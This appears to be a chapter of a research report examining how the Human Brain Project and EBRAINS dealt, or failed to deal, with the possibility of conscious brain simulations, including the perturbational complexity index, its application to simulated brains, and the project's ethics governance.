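The best reason for postponing the question was that the ethics staff had limited time and money. The Ethics and Society programme had about €3 million for the first 30 months, out of a total project cost of €72.5 million. That budget had to pay for philosophy, foresight, public consultation and a growing amount of compliance work. The HBP also wanted to use the records of real patients, who could certainly be harmed. Some of the Lab's recommendations on medical data went into the Opinion on privacy that the ethics programme wrote with the Ethics Advisory Board. A long study of whether a simulated piece of rat cortex had feelings would probably have done less good than this work on privacy.

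Another reason was concern about hype. Some of the scientists who protested against the Human Brain Project in 2014 did not believe it could simulate a human brain in ten years. An official inquiry into the moral status of that simulated brain could have looked like more overselling and might have led the public to think a conscious machine was nearly ready.

There was also no accepted way to test a simulation for consciousness, as Walker had acknowledged in his interview. The Lab's methods were good for finding out what scientists and the public thought about a technology, but they could not have shown whether a model felt pain. An inconclusive report on that question might have seemed a poor use of public money.

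These are good reasons for devoting few resources to the question, but weaker reasons for ignoring it. The Lab used scenarios that resembled science fiction in its workshops on dual use, and a similar workshop on a brain model that seemed to be in pain would have cost little. The HBP could also have discussed the subject without exaggerating its progress, by stating that none of its models was a serious candidate for consciousness and describing what would change that assessment. This would have calmed the hype a little. The lack of a test is a reason to avoid any confident answer, including the answer that there is nothing to worry about.

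### What would have reopened the question

The case against waiting starts from a problem described in the early 1980s by David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what needs changing. By the time they know, change is slow and expensive. The Foresight Lab's staff regarded this dilemma as one of the main difficulties of their work.

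Rules for brain simulation were easier to introduce while the software had few users. The HBP could then have required researchers, for example, to keep a record of long runs or to get a second opinion before simulating severe pain in a large model. Such rules are much harder to introduce once many outside laboratories have built their work around a shared platform, which is what the HBP wanted them to do. Some of that early period had already passed when the HBP and its ethics programme began, because Blue Brain, SpiNNaker and the forerunner of BrainScaleS had all started eight years earlier, in 2005.

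Early rules can also be bad. A limit on the number of neurons, for instance, might have delayed harmless research while allowing a small model that could suffer. But the HBP could have revised a simple rule as it learned more, and a requirement that applied only to very large or very realistic models would have affected few of its researchers.

The more serious fault was that nobody said what event would reopen the question. An estimate of "many, many decades" is useful for planning only if someone rechecks it from time to time. The Lab could have asked the same senior researchers what they would expect to see ten years before the first conscious machine. Their answers would have been guesses, but later researchers could have compared them with what happened.

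Model size could have served as a crude trigger for a review of possible consciousness. If a project had set such a trigger in 2016, the Shenzhen team's human-sized model of September 2026 would have led someone to convene a panel of experts, though the panel might have quickly dismissed the model.

Postponing the question also meant that someone had to be there later to decide when the time had come. The Lab's role in the HBP ended in 2020 and the project ended in 2023, long before the date the researchers had in mind. Aicardi and colleagues wrote that the Lab had made some researchers more aware of ethical issues, but that foresight needs mechanisms that let it influence a project's priorities. Their example of success was the working group on dual use, but there was never a similar group for the possibility of a conscious simulation.

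## Measures of consciousness and whether they were applied to simulations

The lack of a test for consciousness was one of the better reasons for putting off the question of conscious simulations, but the HBP was also funding research on how to detect consciousness in people who cannot speak or move. Its clinicians had a promising measure, and its modellers eventually calculated it in simulated brains to learn about human brains, not to find out whether the models felt anything.

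### A test for patients who cannot answer

Doctors usually check whether a brain-injured patient is conscious by looking for responses, such as moving a finger when asked or following a moving object with the eyes. But some patients are aware and cannot respond. Two months before the Human Brain Project (HBP) began, Casali and colleagues (2013) introduced a measure that needs no cooperation from the patient, the perturbational complexity index (PCI), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. According to *A closer look at scientific advances*, a booklet from the HBP's last year, HBP scientists in Milan developed the method and colleagues in Liège helped to test it.

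PCI rests on the idea that a conscious brain is both integrated and differentiated, meaning that its regions affect one another but do not all do the same thing. The test disturbs the brain and works out how complicated the response is:

1. **Magnetic pulse.** A coil against the head carries a current of about 5,000 amperes for a few hundred microseconds. As Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, its magnetic field passes through the skull and creates an electric field in the cortex just below, which disturbs the neurons there.
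2. **EEG recording.** Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity for the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat the pulse, typically more than 100 times, and average the recordings so that unrelated activity mostly cancels out.
3. **Binary pattern.** A computer estimates which patches of cortex produced the signals. It then fills in a grid with a row for each patch and a column for each moment, writing 1 where the pulse caused a statistically significant response and 0 everywhere else.
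4. **Compression.** A Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of the methods that shrink computer files, counts how many different "words" it needs to rebuild the grid.
5. **Normalisation.** The computer divides this count by the grid's entropy, which depends on how evenly it is split between ones and zeros. Without this step, a grid with very few ones would score low however they were arranged.

Two short strings show how the last two steps work:

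- String A: 0101010101010101
- String B: 0100111010001011

The algorithm reads from the left and ends a word as soon as it has a sequence that has not occurred before. In string A, the first two words are 0 and 1. The other fourteen digits repeat that pair, so they count as a single word, for a total of three words. String B divides into seven words, which are 0, 1, 00, 11, 101, 000 and 1011.

The entropy is H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of ones. Both strings have eight ones and eight zeros, so p is ½ and H is 1. Dividing by H leaves the scores at 3 and 7. The full index also corrects for the length of the pattern, so that the much larger grids from real brains score between 0 and 1.

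A string of coin tosses would also score high without being conscious. The pulse, the averaging and the significance test are meant to remove random activity, leaving mostly the brain's own reaction.

Casali and colleagues used 208 recording sessions from 52 people. Healthy volunteers scored 0.44 to 0.67 when awake, and 0.12 to 0.31 in deep sleep or under one of three anaesthetics. One volunteer scored 0.46 in the stage of sleep associated with vivid dreams, and reported a dream on waking. Six patients in a vegetative state, who were awake but showed no awareness, scored no higher than the sleepers. Two patients who were fully aware but could communicate only with their eyes scored 0.51 to 0.62.

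The score depended much less on the strength of the response than on its variety. In one sleeping volunteer, a stronger pulse set off activity across much of the cortex, but the regions reacted in much the same way, so the pattern compressed easily and the score stayed below 0.25.

The main validation study came three years later. *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) reports tests on 150 people who could say afterwards whether they had been conscious. One cut-off separated the conscious from the unconscious cases without error. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (Breyton, Fousek and colleagues, 2025) gives this cut-off as 0.31.

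The perfect result slightly overstates the measure's accuracy, because Casarotto and colleagues chose the cut-off to fit those same 150 people. In a more informative test on new patients, the measure detected 94.7% of 38 who were minimally conscious, meaning that they showed small but definite signs of awareness. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, a later replication with 24 patients, reports a similar figure of 92%.

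Nine of the 43 vegetative patients in the 2016 study also scored in the conscious range. They may have been conscious but unable to show it, so their own reports could not confirm the result. The index is still credible for these patients because high scores have accompanied consciousness in other human brains. The same score from a simulation is much weaker evidence because a simulation does not have a human brain.

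### The same test inside The Virtual Brain

The HBP connected its research on detecting consciousness with its work on brain models. According to the booklet, the project's clinical scientists worked with theoretical neuroscientists in Paris who simulated different brain states to help interpret the PCI data. Goldman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) describe the result in *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*. They used The Virtual Brain, the modelling platform that had joined the HBP.

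Their model divides the human cortex into 68 regions and connects them according to brain scans. It represents each region with three values rather than individual neurons: the average firing rate of the excitatory cells, the average firing rate of the inhibitory cells, and "adaptation", which is how much the excitatory cells tire as they fire. A few hundred numbers therefore describe the whole simulated cortex at any moment, and the model runs on an ordinary workstation.

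In a living brain, chemicals such as acetylcholine reduce adaptation during waking. Goldman and colleagues imitated this by changing the strength of adaptation in their model. Without adaptation, the model's regions were irregularly active, as in waking, while strong adaptation produced slow waves across the model, as in deep sleep. The team then stimulated the right premotor cortex for 50 milliseconds, at three different strengths, and calculated PCI from 40 runs at each setting. The scores were typically higher in the wake-like states and fell sharply between the two strongest levels of adaptation, 40 and 60 picoamperes.

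Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025) extended the method to anaesthesia in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*. They imitated drugs such as propofol by lengthening inhibitory signals from 5 milliseconds to 7. For drugs such as ketamine and xenon, which block a type of excitatory receptor, they shortened excitatory signals from 5 milliseconds to 3.75. They ran each condition 60 times. Simulated sleep and both kinds of simulated anaesthesia scored far below simulated waking, and the differences were much too large to be due to chance.

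The ketamine result is a problem for using PCI to test whether a model has experiences. Breyton and colleagues analysed recordings from 15 volunteers, five each under xenon, propofol and ketamine. Those under xenon and propofol scored low and remembered nothing. Those under ketamine were also unresponsive, but they scored in the conscious range and later reported dreams. Sacha and colleagues simulated both ketamine and xenon with a single setting, which produced low scores. That fits xenon but not ketamine. A researcher relying on the score would have judged a simulated ketamine patient unconscious, although a real one would probably have been dreaming.

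Breyton and colleagues also built their own 84-region model and varied how strongly the regions influenced one another. With weak connections the regions mostly acted independently, and with strong ones they settled into a fixed pattern. At intermediate strengths, a pulse could make the model's activity up to five times as complex as without it.

In another study, *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity*, the modellers stimulated 90 regions one at a time in models of individual people. The average scores were 130 for healthy people, 122 for minimally conscious patients and 116 for unresponsive ones. The averages are in the right order, but scores within each group varied by much more than the gaps between them, so a single score would be weak evidence of which group a model belonged to.

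None of these results can show that a simulation "passed" the 0.31 cut-off. Breyton and colleagues' simulated score is a ratio to the model's own baseline, and the averages of 116 to 130 come from a version of the index with a different scale. Goldman and colleagues followed the original method more closely but applied it to firing rates instead of EEG. Researchers set the cut-off using data from people who could report their experiences, and there is no equivalent group of simulations for setting a new one.

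### What the modellers made of the scores

Goldman and colleagues observed that PCI and the other properties they had reproduced all reflect neural correlates of consciousness. They concluded that the model could help explain conscious and unconscious states in people and might be useful in medicine. They did not discuss whether the model itself might experience anything in its wake-like state. Sacha and colleagues, who hoped their method would help predict the effects of anaesthetics, did not discuss this question for their model either. Breyton and colleagues sought a measure that hospitals could use more easily than one that requires a magnetic pulse.

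This was reasonable for such simple models. Even a functionalist would probably not expect a few hundred averages to have the organisation that matters for consciousness. A sentence explaining this would still have been useful, because the same team could later apply the same test to a model with individual neurons, where the answer is less obvious.

The modellers had some contact with the HBP's philosophers. Goldman and colleagues cited the 2021 paper on virtual brains by Kathinka Evers and Arleen Salles, but only when they introduced the idea of a "digital twin", a model personalised to one individual. Evers and Salles were also among the many researchers who wrote *The coming decade of digital brain research* (Amunts, Axer and colleagues, 2024), a research plan that the HBP initiated. Its introduction suggests that machines able to simulate consciousness could help to solve the "hard problem"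 of why there is any experience at all. The passage presents such machines as a scientific opportunity and does not mention what researchers might owe them.

### Six indicators and a robot with whiskers

The HBP also produced a method for assessing consciousness, intended for machines as well as animals. In their 2019 paper, Cyriel Pennartz, Michele Farisco and Evers started from the view that consciousness serves to give an animal an overview of its body and surroundings, drawn from several senses at once, which helps it make complex decisions. They then proposed six indicators of such an overview that an outside observer could look for.

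No single indicator is decisive, so the three authors suggested combining the scores into a graded overall judgement, much as doctors add up eye, speech and movement responses on the Glasgow Coma Scale. They judged that the robots and neural networks of the time were not conscious. They also recommended observing machines over long periods, as biologists observe animals, because a machine might pass a short test by imitation.

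The HBP had a suitable subject in WhiskEye, a robot modelled on a rat. It has two small cameras for eyes and 24 artificial whiskers around a large nose. The project's researchers used the Neurorobotics Platform to develop the brain-inspired models that trained it. Pennartz was a co-author of the paper on its learning system, so one of the people who wrote the indicators also helped to build a machine they could have assessed. The HBP's description of the robot does not mention them. Based on that description, a rough assessment would look like this:

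| Indicator | What an observer looks for | WhiskEye |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed behaviour and model-based learning | Using knowledge of the world to choose actions, and changing course when a goal loses its value | Partial: it explores and learns, but the description includes no flexible goals |
| Anatomy and physiology | Structures that can combine several senses into one representation | Partial: its network combines vision and touch, but is far simpler than a rat's brain |
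| Psychometrics and metacognition | Fine perceptual judgements, and signs of knowing how reliable they are | Not shown |
| Episodic memory | Remembering what happened, where and when | Not shown: recognising a place is not the same as recalling an event |
| Illusions and ambiguous images | Being fooled as people are, or switching between two ways of seeing one image | Not shown, though easy to test |
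| Visuospatial behaviour | Acting on a stable picture of where things are | Partial: it moves around and can reconstruct objects |

WhiskEye does best on the features its builders tried to copy, but would get a low score overall. That score would match the paper's general conclusion about robots, and gives no reason to worry about switching WhiskEye off.

The indicators are much harder to apply to most of the HBP's simulations, because all of them except anatomy require behaviour, which a model without a body can't produce. Blue Brain's simulated piece of rat cortex would have scored close to zero, but so would an awake but completely paralysed person. PCI requires no behaviour. Researchers would have had to use it for an isolated model of a whole brain, and could have added the indicators once the model controlled a robot.

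### Why a high score in a simulation is disputed

PCI measures a pattern of activity, so anything that produces the same pattern gets the same score. A program that played back a recording of an awake person's brain response after each pulse would score as high as that person did, though few people would call the recording conscious. A simulation differs from a recording because it calculates its response and would respond differently to a different pulse, but a researcher could not tell the two apart from the score alone.

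Modellers also choose their equations and settings so that the model behaves like a brain. Goldman and colleagues' model reproduced the difference between waking and sleep, which was good evidence that they had understood something about the mechanism but poor evidence that the model had experiences.

Farisco, writing as an HBP researcher, makes a more basic objection in a post on Uppsala University's ethics blog. Healthy conscious people have complex brain activity, but he argues that this does not make complexity necessary or sufficient for consciousness in every other case. He was thinking of brain-injured patients, and accepted that the measure is useful in hospitals. His objection is stronger for a computer, which differs from a healthy brain far more than an injured brain does.

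The most awkward objection comes from integrated information theory, which helped inspire PCI. Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, was one of Casali's co-authors. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a whole, in a way that is lost if you divide the system. This quantity is called Φ (phi). Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole human brain, because there are far too many ways to divide it, and PCI serves as a rough practical substitute.

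Integrated information theory applies to a computer's physical parts, not to the neurons its program simulates. A neuron in a brain acts directly on thousands of others, but a simulated neuron is a set of numbers in memory that the processor fetches, updates and stores. The parts that physically affect one another are transistors. Each responds to only a few others, and their wiring is much the same whatever program the computer runs. Tononi and Koch therefore concluded that an ordinary computer simulating a brain would experience next to nothing, although chips that physically imitate neurons might be an exception.

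If they are right, a perfect simulation of an awake brain would have a high PCI but feel nothing. The score works in people because a complex response in a brain comes from physically integrated parts. In a simulation, the response has the same shape but a different physical cause.

Integrated information theory is far from established, and in 2023 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. Functionalists reject its conclusion about computers, but they also have no reason to treat a high PCI as proof of consciousness, since two systems with the same score can be organised very differently. Neither side can therefore treat the score as proof that a simulation is conscious, and the case for using it in simulations must be more modest.

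### What a welfare check could have shown

By early 2023 the HBP had what it needed for a simple welfare check. Goldman and colleagues' code was public, and calculating PCI took little computing power compared with running a large simulation. The project could have asked anyone running a whole-brain model to calculate PCI before and during an experiment.

Such a check would have been most useful for comparing a model with itself. If a drug had worked on one of the simulated coma patients that Farisco, Evers and Hellgren Kotaleski proposed, the model's score would have risen from its coma-like range towards its wake-like range. Researchers could have used the scores to identify the runs that most resembled waking, though the scores would not have shown that anyone had woken up. The researchers could then have considered whether they needed to repeat those runs hundreds of times.

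A low score would have been mildly reassuring. If a pulse dies out near where it started, the model lacks a feature that PCI studies have found very consistently in conscious people. *Consciousness and complexity*, a review of two decades of such research, reported that every study it covered found higher complexity when consciousness was present. But a model can also score low because it is inaccurate, as the simulated ketamine patient shows. It would also be unwise to treat a low score as proof that a model isn't conscious, because there is still no established method for measuring consciousness objectively, even in people, according to a recent study of dreaming under sedation.

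High scores would have caused more practical trouble. A check that flagged every wake-like pattern would have flagged a 68-region model on a workstation, so researchers would soon have learned to ignore the check. The HBP would have had to limit it to models above some level of detail. PCI does not help in choosing that level, because a coarse model and a detailed one can give equally complex responses, although a functionalist would worry much more about the detailed one.

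Neither tool could have detected suffering. As Farisco points out, complexity measures concern the level of consciousness. They do not measure what an experience is like, including whether it is good or bad. PCI would not distinguish a person in agony from a person enjoying a concert, because both are fully awake. If the HBP had built a conscious model of severe depression, PCI could have given it the same score as a model of a healthy, contented brain. The six indicators are not much better, because they concern perception, memory and choice, not pain.

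## Whether any research was constrained

Neither Blue Brain nor the Human Brain Project (HBP) appears to have stopped, delayed, reduced or redesigned a simulation because it might be conscious. The HBP's ethics work did restrict how researchers used patients' data and the project's brain-like computers. A protest by other neuroscientists also greatly changed the simulation programme, but for reasons unrelated to consciousness.

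### How good the evidence is

The evidence on the HBP comes mainly from people who would have wanted to report such a case. Guerrero's 2023 overview lists ethical issues for all nine work packages, often with the team's response. The teams acted on an insecure web connection, incomplete conflict-of-interest forms and the shortage of women among speakers at events, but none reported acting on a simulation that might be conscious. In Bitsch's collection, the ethics staff looked back on ten years of work and described what they were proud of. None of them mentioned a redesigned simulation, which would have been an excellent example of ethics changing science.

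The lack of any record of constrained research is fairly strong evidence that the HBP never imposed a formal limit, but weak evidence about informal choices. A modeller may have privately decided against simulating pain, or dropped a plan after talking to one of the philosophers. The minutes of the Ethics Advisory Board could also contain a case that isn't in the published summaries. The evidence on Blue Brain is weaker still, because that project published much less about how it handled ethics.

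### Rules on patients' data

The HBP's ethics rules had the most effect on work with medical records. Its Medical Informatics Platform used two servers. One held pseudonymised data, in which codes replace patients' names, and only local doctors and researchers could use it. The other held anonymised data for wider use. The software returned only combined results, so users could not retrieve individual records. Hospitals needed informed consent to enter data.

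Similar rules covered a second platform, which shared recordings from electrodes inside patients' brains. It also had to block searches that could single out one patient. The HBP's supercomputing network did not accept data that would let someone identify the person it came from.

These rules had a scientific drawback. The researchers who studied the brain networks behind consciousness worried that fully anonymised data would lose much of its value. As a compromise, they suggested publishing a range around the true values instead of every detail.

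Personal data could also leave the EU, because the SpiNNaker computer is in Britain and part of the supercomputing network is in Switzerland. The HBP relied on the European Commission's finding that both countries protect such data adequately.

Damian Eke wrote in Bitsch's collection that the EU's 2010 directive on animal experiments shaped EBRAINS's rules on animal data. He hoped later rules would also address differences in animal welfare.

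The project's last public consultation was also about data. In 2021 and 2022 the Danish Board of Technology brought together more than 450 citizens and 25 experts in six countries to discuss "disease signatures", patterns in medical data that identify a brain disorder. They recommended an independent European board to oversee how researchers collect and share data. The organisers had chosen the topic with HBP researchers to make the project more likely to use the results. That was sensible, but it made the public unlikely to raise a problem the researchers were not already working on.

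### The ban on harmful uses

EU funding rules already limited the HBP to civilian work. The ethics programme's 2018 Opinion went further and defined "dual use of concern" as political, security, intelligence or military uses that could threaten citizens' peace, health, safety, security or well-being. According to Guerrero, anyone who wanted to use the HBP's brain-like computers had to sign the EBRAINS user agreement, which prohibits such uses.

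This did restrict what people could do with a simulation, but it was meant to protect citizens. A scientist who simulated severe pain in a large network for medical research would probably not have broken it, even if the network could suffer.

The ban also didn't always apply to technology supplied to others. The Manchester group had sold or lent SpiNNaker boards only under a strict academic licence. But it had developed the hardware outside the HBP, so nothing required it to keep that restriction in future.

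The Neurorobotics Platform team had even less control because it had released its software under the GNU General Public License, which allows anyone to run, copy and change a program for any purpose. The team admitted that it could not restrict military use or prevent misuse. It added a disclaimer to its website and documentation, suggested a risk-benefit analysis, and called for a policy on the conflict between open science and preventing misuse.

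A rule to protect simulations would have met the same obstacle, because the team could not have stopped someone from downloading the platform and running a model that showed signs of pain. But the HBP could have set conditions for using its own servers and supercomputers, whatever the software's licence. The largest and most detailed models need a supercomputer, so the project could have controlled the simulations that were most likely to matter.

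### What did redirect the simulations

In June 2014 the HBP submitted a plan for its next funding phase that removed a neuroscience subproject and its 18 laboratories. On 7 July, critics published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). Within three days, more than 500 scientists had signed it, according to Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014), and the total eventually passed 800.

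The signatories argued that the project's approach was too narrow, its governance poor, and its consortium not flexible or open enough. They wanted the Commission to examine the science and the management before renewing the funding, which was about €50 million a year for the core project and a similar amount for partner projects. If a proper review was impossible, they wanted the money to go to broader neuroscience research, preferably through grants to individual investigators. They also threatened to boycott the partner projects.

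The signatories' reasons did not include consciousness or research ethics. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*, one signatory, the neuroscientist Zach Mainen, called the HBP a narrow computing project without a realistic plan for understanding how the brain works. The complaints about openness were ethical only in the broad sense that they concerned how the project treated other scientists and public money.

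According to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, the HBP said it was saddened by the letter and invited the signatories to a scientific discussion. In October 2014 its board of directors started a mediation process under Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany. Theil (2015) reports in *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It* that a committee of 27 scientists reviewed both sides' arguments, and all but two agreed with the critics on almost every point.

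The leadership changed before the committee's report came out. On 26 February 2015, the board voted to disband the three-person executive committee of Henry Markram, Richard Frackowiak and Karlheinz Meier, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project*. A 22-member governing board replaced it, according to Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*.

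The mediators published their report on 19 March. According to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), they criticised the concentration of power in a few leading scientists, especially Markram. They also told the directors to break the planned brain simulation into smaller, better-defined problems, and wanted the project to bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience, which the June plan had cut. Research Professional News also reported their warning that the HBP faced less EU money, wider goals and national funders reluctant to take part.

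The Commission's own reviewers reported the same month. Grant, in *Human Brain Project Reviewed*, summed up their message as reform or die, and described recommendations on governance and on how the project's groups worked together. In slides for funders that September, the Human Brain Project called what seems to be the same review positive and listed the critics' complaints under two headings, "Governance" and "Cognitive architecture". None of these accounts mentions the moral status of a simulation as a reason for reform.

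The reform may still have done more than any of the HBP's ethics work to prevent a conscious simulation, because smaller models of particular functions are less likely to be conscious than a whole simulated brain. The recommendation on cognitive neuroscience may have slightly raised the chance of one, since that field studies abilities such as perception and memory, which many theories connect with consciousness. But any protection was accidental, and the HBP's ethics rules would not have slowed Markram's plan if other neuroscientists had thought it was good science.

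### What the ethics work cost

In Bitsch's collection, Kathinka Evers said that about 5% of the HBP's budget went to social science and the humanities, with a quarter of that for philosophy and neuroethics. The share may have been smaller at times, since the programme's budget for the first 30 months was roughly 4% of the total. The table therefore also includes 3% as a cautious lower figure.

The total budget is uncertain too, so the table uses both the €400 million core budget and a total of €607 million. The larger figure may include non-EU money, since the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering digital neuroscience* counts partners' contributions in it. All the amounts for ethics and philosophy below are estimates.

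| Total budget | Share for ethics and society | Ethics and society, ten years | Philosophy and neuroethics, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| €400 million | 3% | €12 million | €3 million |
| €400 million | 5% | €20 million | €5 million |
| €607 million | 3% | €18 million | €4.6 million |
| €607 million | 5% | €30 million | €7.6 million |

Philosophy therefore received roughly €300,000 to €760,000 a year, enough for a small research group. Evers listed five main topics for this group, two of which were simulation and "digital twins and virtual brains". If all five had received equal shares, these two would together have had about €1.2 million to €3 million over the ten years. Most of that work was about what a simulation can explain, so the HBP probably spent far less on what obligations researchers might have to a simulation.

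This was a generous budget by the standards of other large brain projects, which funded no ethics research of their own. The HBP had no policy on conscious simulations, but a lack of money can't be the reason, since a few philosophers and modellers could have drafted a short policy in weeks.

### Why nobody set a limit

The simplest explanation for the lack of constraints is that the models were too limited to need any. The Human Brain Project (HBP) ended without a simulated human brain, and its detailed models covered only parts of brains. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from his book published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung wrote that nobody had come close to simulating the whole nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, even though it has only about 300 neurons and scientists had already mapped its wiring.

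The models' simplicity is a good reason to think the lack of a limit did no harm. It is less convincing as an explanation of why there was no limit, because nobody at the HBP seems to have examined the models and decided they were too simple to be conscious. If someone had, the 2023 entry on artificial sentience could have cited that decision instead of leaving the question open.

Seung also criticised Blue Brain for having no clear test of success, so nobody could tell whether its models were getting closer to a real brain. This was also an ethical problem, because without a way to measure that closeness, nobody can specify how close a model may get before someone has to check on its welfare.

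The lack of a trigger for review explains more. Animal research law requires a review if the subject is a live vertebrate, whether or not the scientist is worried. The HBP had a similar process for dual use. Inga Ulnicane, who worked on the subject, wrote in Bitsch's collection that the ethics rapporteurs had to consider dual use in their yearly lists, and that a working group met every two months to discuss any concerns. For conscious simulations, there was no definition, standing question or regular meeting. A scientist could run a larger or more realistic model than anyone had before without the rules requiring a second opinion.

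A trigger for review would probably not have stopped any of the Human Brain Project's simulations. But it would have required reviewers to write down why they thought a model felt nothing, and later reviewers could have checked whether those reasons still applied to a better model.

The third explanation is that the advisers lacked the power to impose a limit. They did lack that power, but there is no sign that they ever asked for a limit and were refused. They could still influence the directors, who set up the working group on their advice about dual use. Advice on military work and personal data may have had more effect because EU rules already covered those subjects and managers had to act on them. Advisers who wanted a limit on brain simulations would have had to persuade the scientists without such a rule.

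At least one adviser, Markus Christen, did not want to try to limit the research. In *The billions for the brain battle*, a column he wrote in the week of the open letter, he called speculation about "conscious computers" emerging from a brain simulation "unduly facile". He was more concerned about how modellers choose between conflicting data, how anyone can review many thousands of lines of code, and whether realistic pictures of a simulation might mislead the scientists who use it. These concerns were reasonable, and he was giving his personal opinion less than a year into the project. But a committee whose members shared his view would have been unlikely to ask for a limit, whatever powers it had.

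## Oversight at EBRAINS and the Open Brain Institute

The HBP's Ethics and Society programme ended with the project in September 2023. EBRAINS, the research infrastructure the HBP left behind, kept a statement of values, an advisory committee and some training material. Its general terms of use and access policy do not mention consciousness or sentience. Blue Brain's work passed to a separate foundation, the Open Brain Institute. Both successors serve outside researchers, so no single project's managers decide what to simulate.

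### What the ethics programme left behind

Stahl and Bitsch wrote that responsible research and innovation (RRI) has no established way to continue after a project ends, whereas technical work can continue through follow-on grants or a spin-off company. European infrastructures depend largely on member states, which pay for the services they consider in their national interest. The EU offered money for the move from the HBP to EBRAINS, but the funding call did not mention RRI, so very little of the money could go to it.

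Before the HBP ended, a task force chaired by the chief executive of EBRAINS discussed what to keep from the project. According to EBRAINS's *Ethics and Society Vision*, its members included Kathinka Evers, Bernd Stahl and Inga Ulnicane, all from the HBP's ethics programme. The task force promised an Ethics and Society Committee and an Ethics and Society Service. EBRAINS's current web page, *Ethics & Society*, describes the committee but not the service, which may never have started or may have a different name.

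The vision commits EBRAINS to anticipating the possible consequences of its research and to making room for reflection on whether the results are ethically acceptable. Both commitments could apply to a simulation that might suffer, but the vision mentions only human interests, such as human rights and the concerns of patients and marginalised minorities. It gives modellers no particular reason to consider whether a simulation could have interests of its own.

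The training toolkit's section on neuroethics has a similar gap. EBRAINS's *Neuroethics* introduces a fictional Doctor Thomas, who treats patients with disorders of consciousness and has to decide how to talk to their families about signs of awareness. It also includes a quiz about ethical self-assessment. Michele Farisco, who had written about simulating such patients' brains, contributed to the text, the video script and the quiz. The format would also have suited a story about a researcher whose simulated patient seems to wake up. Stahl and Bitsch warned that toolkits soon lose their influence unless someone pays to maintain them and gives researchers a reason to use them.

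### The Ethics and Society Committee

EBRAINS set up the promised committee and published a list of members in May 2024 (EBRAINS 2024). A year later, it listed eight members, including the neuroethicists Judy Illes and Marcello Ienca (EBRAINS 2025). Ulnicane, who had worked on dual use in the HBP, provided some continuity. Evers, Farisco and Arleen Salles, who wrote most of the HBP's papers on simulation and consciousness, were not on the 2025 list.

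The committee also advises EBRAINS 2.0, an EU-funded project with more than 50 partners that is developing the infrastructure further. The *Handbook on EBRAINS Good Governance* (Grasenick, Kämpfer and Anderson, 2025) describes its role there. The members meet at least quarterly. They develop guidelines and requirements, look for gaps and new developments, and recommend experts when unusual questions come up. They may not work on the project or receive money from it. The EU grant also requires a separate, independent Ethics Advisor, who watches for ethical problems and advises the partners on dilemmas.

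This mandate is clearer than the one the HBP gave its first committees, and it covers simulated consciousness, but the committee can still only advise. A Leadership Board, made up of the leaders of the project's eight work packages, makes the day-to-day decisions. Viktor Jirsa, who leads the modelling and simulation package, is also the chief science officer of EBRAINS. Advice to halt a simulation would therefore go to a board that includes the person responsible for simulation. He might well be the best judge of what the model can do, but he would also have the most to lose from stopping it. According to the handbook, people with roles in both organisations need to handle conflicts of interest carefully.

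EBRAINS 2.0 has improved on one part of the HBP's oversight, the way project members raise concerns. It holds an open online meeting at least every three months, where members can discuss difficulties with colleagues from other fields, and it plans private sessions with outside advisers for anyone who wants anonymous advice. A junior modeller might find it easier to raise an unusual worry about a simulation in these settings than to put it on a yearly list of issues, as the HBP's ethics rapporteurs did.

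The committee's visible work so far has been about people. Its chair suggested that the project distinguish ordinary professional links from real conflicts of interest, and the project adopted the idea. In 2026 the committee helped produce a public guide to protecting brain data, which the International Brain Initiative's *New 'Mind Your Mind' guide to protecting brain data published* (2026) announced. The committee may have given other advice in private.

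The committee has much less staff support than the HBP's ethics bodies had. In EBRAINS 2.0, the task for coordinating the ethics requirements also covers organising meetings and minutes, managing declarations of interest and drafting the gender equality plan.

### Ethics as compliance

In 2019 Stahl and colleagues criticised research ethics for narrowing into compliance. A committee checks a proposal against a fixed set of principles, the researchers make the changes it asks for, and the discussion ends once the proposal is approved. They preferred the continuing discussion that responsible research and innovation (RRI) involves, because new technology raises problems that nobody foresaw when the principles were written.

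The EU's latest plans for EBRAINS partly support their concern. CORDIS's *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research for health* describes a 2026 funding call to run and extend the infrastructure. Applicants must provide supercomputing, add AI tools, attract industrial users and align with European rules on sharing health data. The text does not mention ethics, though the EU's general ethics checks, like those the HBP's compliance survey followed, still apply to whoever receives the funding.

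Still, compliance rules can bind researchers whom conversation would not reach. The HBP's philosophers could at least invite the project's modellers to a meeting, but a researcher who logs in to EBRAINS from another country may never meet an ethicist, and will probably think about simulated consciousness only if a form requires it. For an infrastructure, the main problem with the compliance system is that it contains no question about the simulation itself.

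### What EBRAINS users agree to

Anyone over 18 can apply for an EBRAINS account. According to the EBRAINS access policy (2022), applicants from a list of trusted institutions go through a simple procedure, and an Access Review Committee considers the others. The committee may also review account holders' requests for services that use a lot of computing power, case by case. This computing power is reserved for brain research.

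EBRAINS (2020) restricts its services to civil applications in its general terms of use. The access policy adds several conditions that someone might try to apply to a simulation that could be sentient:

| Condition | Would it protect the simulation? |
|---|---|
| Civil use only | No, since medical research on a suffering model would be civil |
| Respect for autonomy, human rights, dignity, non-discrimination and social benefit | Only if the user already thought the model had moral status |
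| Responsible research and innovation | It might prompt some thought, but requires no particular step |
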